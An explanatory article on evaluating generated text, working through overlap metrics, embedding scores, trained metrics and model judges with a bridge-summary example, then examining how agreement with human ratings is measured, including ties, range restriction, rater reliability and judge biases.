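# Cheap automatic proxies and model-based judges for evaluating generated text and other outputs

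## What are cheap proxies, model judges and human ratings?

Evaluating generated output means scoring the quality of machine-made text, code, data or images. A human rating is a score given by a person who has read the output. A model judge is a large language model prompted to grade an output or pick the better of two. A cheap proxy is a score calculated inexpensively, without prompting a large model for a verdict, such as the share of words that the output has in common with a known good answer. It stands in for a human rating because human ratings are slow and cost money.

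Researchers often use more than one of these in the same paper. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from four conferences held between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers reported an automatic metric. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used a model judge and 43% used human evaluators.

Generated text is hard to evaluate because two good answers to the same request can differ in nearly every word, and changing a single word can make a good answer bad.

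### One source, one reference, three candidates

Take a short news item as the source: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs after engineers found cracks in two supports. It will reopen in June." Someone has written a summary of it, "the council will close the bridge until June", and this known good answer is the reference. Three systems then produce one candidate summary each:

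- the paraphrase: "councillors voted to shut the crossing until June"
- the near copy: "the council will close the bridge until July"
- the irrelevance: "the museum will open a new gallery today"

All four summaries have eight words and no punctuation, which keeps the arithmetic short. Most readers would rank the paraphrase first. The summary with the wrong month could be better or worse than the one about a different story, depending on whether the reader plans to drive over the bridge in June.

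Human raters can record such opinions in several ways, and the most codified methods are in machine translation. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe the protocols behind ten years of data from WMT, the field's annual competition. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a lower score is better. In error span annotation, the newest protocol, expert raters mark the errors and their severity, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. An MQM-style rater who counted "July" as a major error would give the near copy 5 and the paraphrase 0.

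In other kinds of text generation, researchers have mostly asked people to fill in rating scales or rank a set of texts, according to *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of the subject (Reiter, 2026). Reiter now sees more studies in which knowledgeable people mark specific problems, because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent and fluency ratings no longer distinguish much between texts.

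### Counting shared words: BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF

Around 2000, developers of translation systems wanted to test their changes more often than they could afford to bring in bilingual raters. In 2002, researchers at IBM proposed BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) as a fast substitute. It is based on the idea that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Scores that measure closeness by counting shared words or characters are called overlap scores.

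BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. There is a catch in this, since a candidate that repeated "the" eight times would have a perfect single-word precision of 8/8. BLEU therefore clips the count: each n-gram in the reference can match only once, and as "the" occurs twice in the reference, the precision falls to 2/8. The full score is

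BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the candidate's length c is at least the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) if the candidate is shorter. Without the penalty the fragment "the council will close" would score a perfect 1, because every n-gram in it occurs in the reference. With c = 4 and r = 8 the penalty is e^(−1), and the fragment gets 0.37.

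For the near copy, 7 of 8 single words match, 6 of 7 pairs, 5 of 6 triples and 4 of 5 runs of four. The product of those fractions is 1/2 and BLEU's brevity penalty is 1, so the score is the fourth root of 1/2, which is 0.84. The paraphrase shares three single words with the reference ("the", "until", "June") and one pair ("until June"), but no triples, so the product and the score are zero. The irrelevant museum notice shares "the" and "will" but no pairs, so BLEU gives it the same score as the paraphrase in this example, even though the paraphrase is a correct summary.

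That is a little unfair, because BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard calculation adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, so zeros are rare, and that people use a smoothed variant to score a single sentence. A common form of smoothing adds one to the top and bottom of every fraction except the single-word one. With this smoothing, the paraphrase scores 0.22 and the irrelevant sentence scores 0.17.

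ROUGE followed in 2004, for summaries. Its simplest versions also count n-grams, but divide by the number in the reference, so they measure recall, which is how much of the reference the candidate covers. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the length of that list, precision is P = L/c, recall is R = L/r, and the usual score is their harmonic mean, F = 2PR/(P + R). With eight words in each text, all three equal L/8. The near copy has L = 7, the paraphrase has L = 3 ("the … until June") and the irrelevant candidate has L = 2 ("the … will").

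chrF does its counting in characters. It computes precision and recall for runs of one to six characters, averages each over the six lengths to get chrP and chrR, and combines them as

chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

The default in the SacreBLEU software library is β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision, according to Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*. The variant chrF+ adds single words, and chrF++ adds both single words and word pairs. Matching characters gives partial credit for related word forms. If the output is "councillors" and the reference is "council", BLEU treats them as different words and gives no credit. For chrF, every run of characters in "council" also occurs in "councillors", so recall is 1. Precision falls from 7/11 for single characters to 2/6 for runs of six and averages 0.51, which gives a chrF score of 0.84.

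Run over the full sentences, with spaces ignored and no smoothing, the overlap scores come out like this:

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Near copy, wrong month | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevance | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The sentence with the wrong month scores highest in every column. It would even outscore a harmless change of wording. A copy of the reference that keeps "June" but replaces "until" with "till" gets a BLEU score of only 0.71, because a change in mid-sentence breaks more n-grams than a change at the end. One invented sentence is not evidence about real test sets, where such accidents may average out over thousands of sentences.

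### Comparing meanings as vectors

Embedding similarity drops the requirement that words match. A neural network turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), after training that tends to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (Σ uᵢvᵢ) / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

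For the toy vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the numerator is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and the denominator is 3 × 3 = 9, so the cosine is 0.89. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. The cosine can range from −1 to 1.

The simplest proxy of this family turns the whole candidate into one vector and the whole reference into another, then takes the cosine between them. Sentence-BERT is one example of a network built to embed whole sentences (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*). Other networks, such as CLIP, place images and texts in the same vector space, and CLIPScore uses the cosine between an image's vector and its caption's vector to measure how well the two fit.

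BERTScore works one level down, on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. The network gives each token a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. BERTScore then pairs every token with its most similar partner in the other text, and averages. If the reference has tokens x₁ … xₖ and the candidate has tokens y₁ … yₘ, then

R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

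F = 2PR/(P + R)

In the bridge example, recall pairs each of the eight words in the reference with a word in the candidate. For the paraphrase, "close" can now pair with "shut" and "bridge" with "crossing", matches that an overlap score misses. For the near copy, seven words have identical partners and "June" will presumably pair with "July". The difference that matters to a driver is then measured by the distance between the embeddings of two month names, and how well embeddings reflect such differences is a separate question.

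Zhang and colleagues show that, with the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU wrongly ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". They also refine their own metric, BERTScore, in two ways. The first is to weight each token by how rare it is in the reference texts, so that "bridge" counts for more than "the". The second is to rescale the raw scores, which fall in a narrow range. For each language and network, they score a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences, call the average b, and convert each score to (score − b)/(1 − b), which doesn't change the ranking of candidates. If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67.

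### Learning from past ratings, and checking form

A trained metric is a smaller model that has learned from human ratings to predict the rating of a new output. The standard older example is *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), which was built for translation. It embeds the source, the candidate and the reference as one vector each, then computes the element-by-element products and absolute differences between the candidate's vector and each of the other two. A small network takes these, along with the candidate's and the reference's own vectors, and outputs a score. Training reduces the squared difference between that score and the human score. MetricX-25, from Juraska and colleagues at Google, puts the same kind of output layer on the 12-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3. Its training data include some synthetic bad translations, among them fluent text unrelated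 to the source, like the museum notice, which is too rare in ordinary rated data for a model to learn from.

Structural checks test form or behaviour, such as whether a JSON file parses and fits its schema, a program compiles and passes its tests, or a summary stays within a word limit. The result is usually pass or fail. If the task were to return a summary of at most ten words inside a valid JSON object, all three candidates could pass, including the museum summary. These checks are more informative for code, because running a program against tests gives some evidence of what it does.

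### Asking a model for a verdict

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the basic ways to use a language model as a judge when the practice was new. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, where no rule-based program can mark the answer and similarity to one reference means little. Reiter adds another reason not to rely on similarity to a reference, which has become stronger since then. If a system may write better than the person who wrote the reference, differing from the reference is no longer a fault. By 2023, language models could also follow grading instructions. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the papers they counted used model judges before that year.

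In direct grading, the judge gets one output and returns a score. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) used a template that names the task and the aspect to grade, such as the fluency of a news summary, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Another version asks for one to five stars. Each candidate in the bridge example would need one call per aspect. Zheng and colleagues point out that absolute scores may drift when the judge model changes.

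In pairwise choice, the judge gets two outputs and names the better one or declares a tie. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives GPT-4o two summaries of an article and four criteria, including factual consistency with the source, and has it reply with a single character, with "E" for equally good. The summaries appear in random order because the order can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested in 2023, gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They suggest asking twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Three systems make three pairs and need six calls, while ten make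 45 pairs and need 90 calls.

Rubric judging splits quality into separate criteria, and the judge assesses each one. A rubric for the bridge summary might require that it mention the closure, give June as the month of reopening, and add nothing absent from the source. The near copy would then fail on a specific criterion, which a reader can look up and dispute more easily than a bare score of 60 out of 100.

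Model judges can also be adapted to a new task by changing the prompt, and they can explain their scores. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists these advantages as well as drawbacks. Slight changes to a prompt can change the scores, and most of the models in use are commercial products that their owners update often, so earlier scores may be impossible to reproduce.

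### With a reference and without

BLEU, ROUGE, chrF and BERTScore are reference-based, meaning they measure how close an output is to a good answer that someone has already written for that test item. The 2020 version of COMET also needs a reference, but it uses the source as well. A reference-free score uses only the output, or the output and its source. Most structural checks are reference-free, although a test suite for code is a kind of reference, since someone had to work out what the program should return.

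Several families of evaluation methods can work with or without a reference. Cosine similarity can compare a summary with either its source or a reference. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 on a mixture of examples with and without references, so one model handles both. A model judge can use a reference if the prompt includes one, and Zheng and colleagues recommend including one for mathematics. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

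An overlap score compares the output only with the reference, so it penalizes the wrong month, "July", the same as any other unmatched word. A judge with the source in its prompt at least has the information to spot the mistake.

### What each kind of score costs

Overlap scores take very little computation once the references exist. On the 2,998 sentences of a German translation test set, Zhang and colleagues timed SacreBLEU at 5.4 seconds and BERTScore at 15.6 seconds on a single gaming graphics card. *DiffScore* (2026) reports 0.01 seconds per text for BARTScore, a proxy that uses the probability a modest language model assigns to the text.

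Trained metrics are also quick to run, but they first need data that people have rated or corrected. Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on 12,000 translations with professional error annotations and another on 173,000 translations that people had corrected. If no such data exists for a language or kind of text, someone has to create it or hope that a metric trained on other data works there too.

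A model judge costs money every time it is used. *SP^2DPO* (2026) lists the components of that cost: the number of items, the calls per item, the input and output tokens per call, their prices, and an allowance for retries. Suppose a judge reads 3,500 tokens and writes 200 for each summary, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Judging a thousand summaries then costs $7 for input and $2 for output. Comparing three candidate summaries in pairs, in both orders, for each of a thousand articles takes 6,000 calls, which cost $54 if each call uses the same number of tokens as before.

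Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, from October 2026, describes the company's evaluation service, which makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day and processes billions of prompt tokens every two weeks. A typical prompt contains a few thousand tokens of instructions, criteria and examples, which are the same for every item, and only a few hundred tokens of the material to be judged. The list price of output tokens is 4 to 6 times that of input tokens. Microsoft moved the repeated text to the front of the prompt so that providers can store it and charge 50 to 90% less for it. Scoring five or six rubrics in one call, instead of making a separate call for each, cut input tokens by 61 to 71%.

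Published prices per verdict vary greatly with the judge and the length of the text it evaluates. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand verdicts on single criteria for three language models, and about one cent per thousand for a small specialised decision model. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending $130.06 on 5,586 such verdicts, or about $23 per thousand, to evaluate long reports written by AI research assistants. Running times for evaluating images also vary greatly. On 1,800 text-image pairs, *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports 5.4 minutes for CLIPScore, 25 minutes for a judge with four billion parameters, and 329 minutes for GPT-5 as judge.

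Human ratings take even longer. Zheng and colleagues ran a public website for a month to collect around 30,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers, while Microsoft's model judges produce that many verdicts in a few hours. Juraska and colleagues call human evaluation the most reliable method for translation, but say it is infeasible to use routinely now that strong new models come out every month.

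## How is agreement tested, and against whose judgement?

An automatic proxy is useful only if its scores agree with a judgement that someone trusts. To test this, researchers collect outputs that have both a proxy score and a human rating, then calculate a single figure for how closely the two agree. There are many ways to calculate this figure, and the choice often changes which proxy comes out best.

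Researchers measure agreement at two levels. At the segment level, they compare the proxy's scores with people's scores for individual outputs, such as one summary or one translated passage. At the system level, they average each system's scores over a whole test set, then check whether the proxy and the people rank the systems in the same order.

### Correlations, ranks and ties

Pearson correlation measures how close the two columns come to a straight-line relation. For proxy scores xᵢ and human ratings yᵢ with means x̄ and ȳ,

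r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. It does not depend on the level or scale of the scores, so a proxy that gives every summary 20 points too many can still reach 1. A single extreme output can also dominate it. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) add one distant point to a noisy example and get a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

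Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson on the ranks, so it ignores how large the gaps between outputs are. Kendall's τ (tau) works on pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the proxy and the people put the same output ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties, τ = (C − D)/(C + D). A common version for data with ties is

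τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ))

where Tₕ counts the pairs that tie only in the human ratings and Tₘ those that tie only in the proxy scores.

Kendall's τ gives a proxy no direct credit for giving two equally good outputs the same score. This matters more as systems improve. In the 2022 WMT data for English to German, professional raters gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither had an error. Deutsch and colleagues instead propose a version of pairwise accuracy that measures the share of all pairs the proxy either ranks correctly or correctly scores as a tie.

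They illustrate the problem with six outputs that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Proxy A scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and proxy B scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs, A gets one wrong. B gets six wrong, because it puts four equally good outputs in an order. The statistics come out like this:

| Statistic | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Spearman | 0.92 | 0.85 |
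| Kendall's τ_b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

By Pearson B is better, by Spearman A is better, and by Kendall there is almost nothing between them.

Accuracy with ties penalizes proxies that return long decimals, because they almost never give two outputs the same score. The 2022 version of COMET tied 1.3% of the English–German pairs, while a judge built on GPT-4 tied 70%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration. They try every candidate threshold ε, treat two outputs as tied if their proxy scores differ by less than ε, and keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In the example, calibration raises B's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67.

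The threshold comes from the same data as the test, and it may not suit other data. For Chinese to English, 23% of pairs tied in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for 2021 worked badly for 2022. The accuracy figure also needs a baseline. On the English–German data, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 0.534, and the best real metric scored only 0.605.

The choice of statistic can determine which proxy ranks first. The GPT-4 judge came first of 18 entries by τ_b, sixth by accuracy with tie calibration, and 15th by an older version of τ that counts every tie in the proxy's scores as an error.

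### Comparing outputs for the same item

Segment-level agreement also depends on which outputs the test compares with each other. Pooling puts the outputs of all systems for all source texts into one list. Comparison within one item computes the statistic separately for each source text, over the outputs that different systems produced from it, and then averages:

within-item agreement = (1/M) × Σⱼ Corr(hⱼ, mⱼ)

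Here M is the number of source texts, and hⱼ and mⱼ are the human and proxy scores of the outputs for text j. This measure ignores whether the proxy distinguishes easy source texts from hard ones. It is the relevant figure for a program that generates several answers to one request and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) avoids it for fiction because two stories written from the same prompt need not resemble each other.

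The averaging can mislead because a correlation is undefined when one of the columns is constant, and in practice researchers drop such items. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a trained metric's scores into a few wide bins. This created ties on the difficult items, which then dropped out of the average, and the reported correlation rose by a large margin. Dropped items had already affected a real comparison. A metric named MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered 773 items and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 items, Metric-X won by 0.296 to 0.281. Accuracy with ties is always defined, so no items drop out.

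### Comparing systems, and ruling out chance

At the system level, plain pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which the proxy's results and human judgements favour the same system. It ignores how certain either result is, so a difference that could easily be due to chance counts as much as a clear one.

A paired permutation test measures that certainty. It starts with two systems' scores on the same articles and computes the difference between their averages. Each shuffle then randomly swaps or keeps the two scores for each article, with equal probability, and the test computes the difference again. If the systems are equally good, the swaps should not matter. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Suppose system X beats system Y by 3, 1 and 2 points on three articles. Of the eight possible combinations of swaps, only the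 one with no swaps gives X an average lead of at least 2 points, so p = 1/8. With only three articles, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/8, however much worse Y is.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, build these p-values into the agreement figure itself. They run 1,000 random shuffles for each pair of systems i and j, once on the human ratings to get pʰ and once on the proxy scores to get pᵐ. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 that j is, and 0.5 that the scores cannot separate them. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

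1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

If the human ratings give 0.02 and the proxy gives 0.45, both rank system i higher, so plain accuracy is 1. Soft accuracy is 0.57, because the proxy barely separates the two systems. If the values are 0.49 and 0.52, plain accuracy is 0 and soft accuracy is 0.97.

Soft accuracy also removes accidental ties between metrics. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so plain accuracy can take only 92 values, and in the 2022 English–German data 21 metrics had only 11 different scores between them. Soft accuracy gave all 21 different scores. WMT has since adopted it for systems, alongside within-item accuracy with tie calibration for segments, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They identify as a flaw that the calculation averages segment scores, which is not how BLEU and chrF score a test set.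 Soft accuracy also depends on the size of the test set, since p-values do, and it does not test how well metrics score individual outputs.

Permutation can also test whether one proxy agrees with people better than another. The evaluator puts both proxies on a common scale, swaps their scores at random, recomputes the two agreement figures, and counts how often the gap between them is as large as the original one. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* instead uses the Williams test, a formula that accounts for the dependence between two proxies' correlations when both scored the same outputs. Such tests are less common than they should be. Oliva and colleagues found that papers introducing new metrics used different datasets, coefficients and significance tests. They also cite resampling work on summaries that produced wide confidence intervals.

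### How 0.30 becomes 0.85

System-level figures are usually much higher than segment-level ones, and most of that comes from averaging. Suppose a proxy's score equals true quality plus random noise. Over all outputs, quality has variance 1 and the noise has variance 10.1. The segment-level correlation is then

√(1 / (1 + 10.1)) = 0.30

which looks poor. Now average over 500 segments for each system. Of the variance in quality, 0.05 comes from differences between systems and the remaining 0.95 from differences between segments. After averaging, quality varies between systems by 0.05 + 0.95/500 = 0.052, and the noise shrinks to 10.1/500 = 0.020. The system-level correlation is

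√(0.052 / (0.052 + 0.020)) = 0.85

Nothing about the proxy has changed. But averaging removes only the noise that differs from segment to segment. Suppose the proxy also gives each system a fixed bonus or penalty, perhaps because some systems happen to use the same vocabulary as the references. If this bias has variance 0.05, it survives the averaging intact, and the correlation becomes

√(0.052 / (0.052 + 0.020 + 0.05)) = 0.65

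| | Segment level | System level, 500 segments | System level, unlimited segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Noise and system bias | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The bias changes the segment-level figure only from 0.300 to 0.299, so a segment-level test would never reveal it. More data would not remove the bias.

For automatic metrics, bias seems to be a bigger problem than noise. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, resampled 1,324 pairs of translation systems from 2016 to 2019. BLEU disagreed with the human choice in 14.1% of pairs, and 12.7 points of that would have remained with unlimited test data and noise-free human labels. For ROUGE on summaries, 29.4 of 29.6 points would have remained. Human ratings are unbiased if quality means what people think on average, but there are few of them, so their averages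 are noisy. Wei and Jia mention a case at WMT where the human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, and a second round of human ratings supported the metrics.

### Three ways to change a coefficient without changing the proxy

A proxy's measured correlation depends heavily on how much quality varies in the sample. Suppose a proxy is better than the one above, with a noise variance of 1, and the quality variance is also 1. Its correlation with quality is √(1/2) = 0.71. If a researcher tests it only on fairly good outputs, whose quality variance is 0.25, the correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25) = 0.45. The same happens with a new generation of models that are all competent. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) attributes high correlations mostly to systems that are far apart, and reports that ROUGE-1, the single-word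 version of ROUGE, has almost no correlation with human judgements among systems whose scores are close.

Statisticians call this range restriction, and university admissions are a familiar example. If a university selects students partly by test score, the correlation between score and later performance among those students depends heavily on how it selected them. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) notes that formulas exist to correct for this, but choosing the right one requires knowing which variable the selection was based on. Scores clustered near the top of a scale cause the same problem. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model judge came within one point of the average human score on a five-point scale in most cases, but the judge and the humans both gave such high scores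 that there was little variation for a rank correlation to measure.

Pooling easy and hard items can raise or lower a coefficient. Suppose 60% of the variance in quality comes from how hard the source article is, and a proxy perfectly measures only that difficulty. Its correlation with quality, pooled over all articles, is √0.6 ≈ 0.77, yet it is useless for choosing between two summaries of the same article. Another proxy could rank the summaries of each article perfectly but score all summaries of long articles too low, and pooling would then make it look worse than it is. The WMT organisers catch misleading successes by entering "sentinel" metrics that lack essential information. One of them scores a translation from the source text alone. If it does well, the test is measuring something other than the ability to judge translations. In 2025 it ranked near the bottom, as it should, under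 within-item comparison.

Disagreement among raters sets a ceiling. If human ratings contain noise, even a perfect measure of quality cannot correlate perfectly with them. The limit is √R, where R is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that would recur with a new set of similar raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this limit together with a second benchmark, the correlation between one rater and the average of all the others. Averaging k raters raises reliability from R₁ to

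Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

A proxy's measured agreement with human judgement depends on how many raters' scores are averaged. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), eighty trained raters each scored the same 140 recordings of language learners, and the reliability of one rater's fluency score was 0.37. A perfect proxy could therefore reach a correlation of only 0.61 with a single rater, 0.80 with the average of three, and 0.99 with the average of all eighty.

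Some claims that a judge beats humans are less impressive than they sound, because they compare the judge with a panel's average and the humans with each other. Individual raters in the speaking study correlated at about 0.39 with one another and at 0.57 to 0.62 with the average of the panel, so an ordinary rater would also "beat" the rater-to-rater figure if compared with the less noisy average. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making* compares the judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the experts' correlations with each other, and finds the judge ahead. A fair test would have compared each expert with the average of the other 15.

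In many datasets, low agreement among people limits how well a judge can agree with them. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's α (alpha), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which falls if two raters use different parts of the scale. By convention, values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions. On the 2025 WMT ratings, agreement among people was below that threshold for nearly all language pairs and subject areas. The exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where people agreed above 0.90 and the four model judges had negative values. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety. People gave them zero, as instructed, but the judges gave them high scores despite having the same instruction.

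### One judge, two panels

The ceiling assumes that the raters are all trying to measure the same thing and differ only by chance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows what happens when this assumption fails. The study uses SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings separate.

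Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, rate the same summaries. Instead of having the model write a number, the study reads the probability it assigns to each of the digits 1 to 5 and takes the weighted average. These are the Pearson correlations for the largest judge, with two human comparisons:

| Dimension | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
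|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores could make a judge look reasonably good in a paper that used the expert ratings and worthless in one that used the crowd ratings.

Random clicking by the crowdworkers does not explain the judge's low agreement with them, because one crowdworker's ratings predict the others' at above 0.6 (last column). A weak judge does not explain it either, because the experts predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised average agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 throughout.

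Narayanan then split the variance of each panel's ratings by source. The system that wrote the summary explains 18 to 34% of the variance in the expert ratings, depending on the dimension, but about 1% in the crowd ratings, which is what shuffled data would give. The article being summarised explains 11 to 16% of the variance in the crowd ratings, against 6% for shuffled data. So the crowdworkers were consistently responding to something about the articles, but their ratings contain almost no information about which summariser is better. Reliability statistics cannot detect this. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the expert average and 0.83 for the crowd average, so both panels would have passed the usual check.

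It is not known why the panels' ratings differ. The panels used different procedures as well as different people, so the gap does not show that crowdworkers are careless. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's α. The evidence also comes from one dataset, one family of older models and one prompt. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to validate judges and found no other that allows the same analysis of individual outputs, mostly because the rest have only one panel or merge the ratings. The direction of the gap may also vary, since Almaghout and colleagues cite a study of 20 language tasks in which models agreed more with non-experts than with experts.

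### When the judge is the standard

Since human ratings are expensive, a tempting shortcut is to validate a cheap proxy against a model judge and rely on earlier evidence that the judge agrees with people. Suppose the proxy and the judge correlate at a, and the judge and people at b. The correlation between the proxy and people can then be anything in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with both a proxy's scores and human scores, the correlation between the proxy and human scores can lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1. This is because each column of scores, after subtracting its mean, can be treated as a vector, and the correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 45.6 degrees. The proxy and human vectors are each that far from the judge's, so they may point in the same direction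 or be up to about 91 degrees apart.

| a and b | Lowest possible correlation between proxy and people | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 |

The chain guarantees a positive correlation only if a² + b² is more than 1.

Suppose a proxy correlates with a judge at a = 0.7, and the judge correlates with people at b = 0.7. The proxy's own correlation with people depends on what the proxy and the judge have in common. If they share only what people also value, then a equals b times that correlation, so it is a/b, or 1. If the proxy is just a noisy copy of the judge, it is ab, or 0.49. If they share something that people do not care about, it can drop to zero. For example, suppose people care only about quality, and a judge's score is the sum of quality and length, which are uncorrelated and have equal variances. This judge correlates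 with people at 0.71. A proxy that only counts words also correlates with the judge at 0.71, but its correlation with people is 0.

Model judges tend to give longer texts higher marks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 recent science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the models then had to revise their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the average gap fell to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of the 74% was a mistake, since a longer summary can contain more information. But any proxy that rises with length, such as a recall score,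 will agree with these judges partly because of length.

Judges also share errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings and at 0.53 with each other. If they shared only what the human ratings measure, they would correlate with each other at about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.1. Noisy human ratings could explain the difference only if their reliability were below 0.2. More likely, both judges respond to features that the human raters ignored. If so, using the second judge to check the first would give false reassurance.

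The solution is to measure the third correlation directly, and even a modest sample improves on the bound. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) scores 4,500 outputs with both automatic metrics and a judge, and adds a human annotator for 180 of them. With 180 items, a measured correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.43, which is wide but much narrower than the bound's range of −0.02 to 1.

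### Do judges prefer their own output?

If the judge is one of the systems under test, or is closely related to one, it might favour that system. This would distort the standard against which the proxy is tested. Favouritism is hard to distinguish from a correct verdict, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

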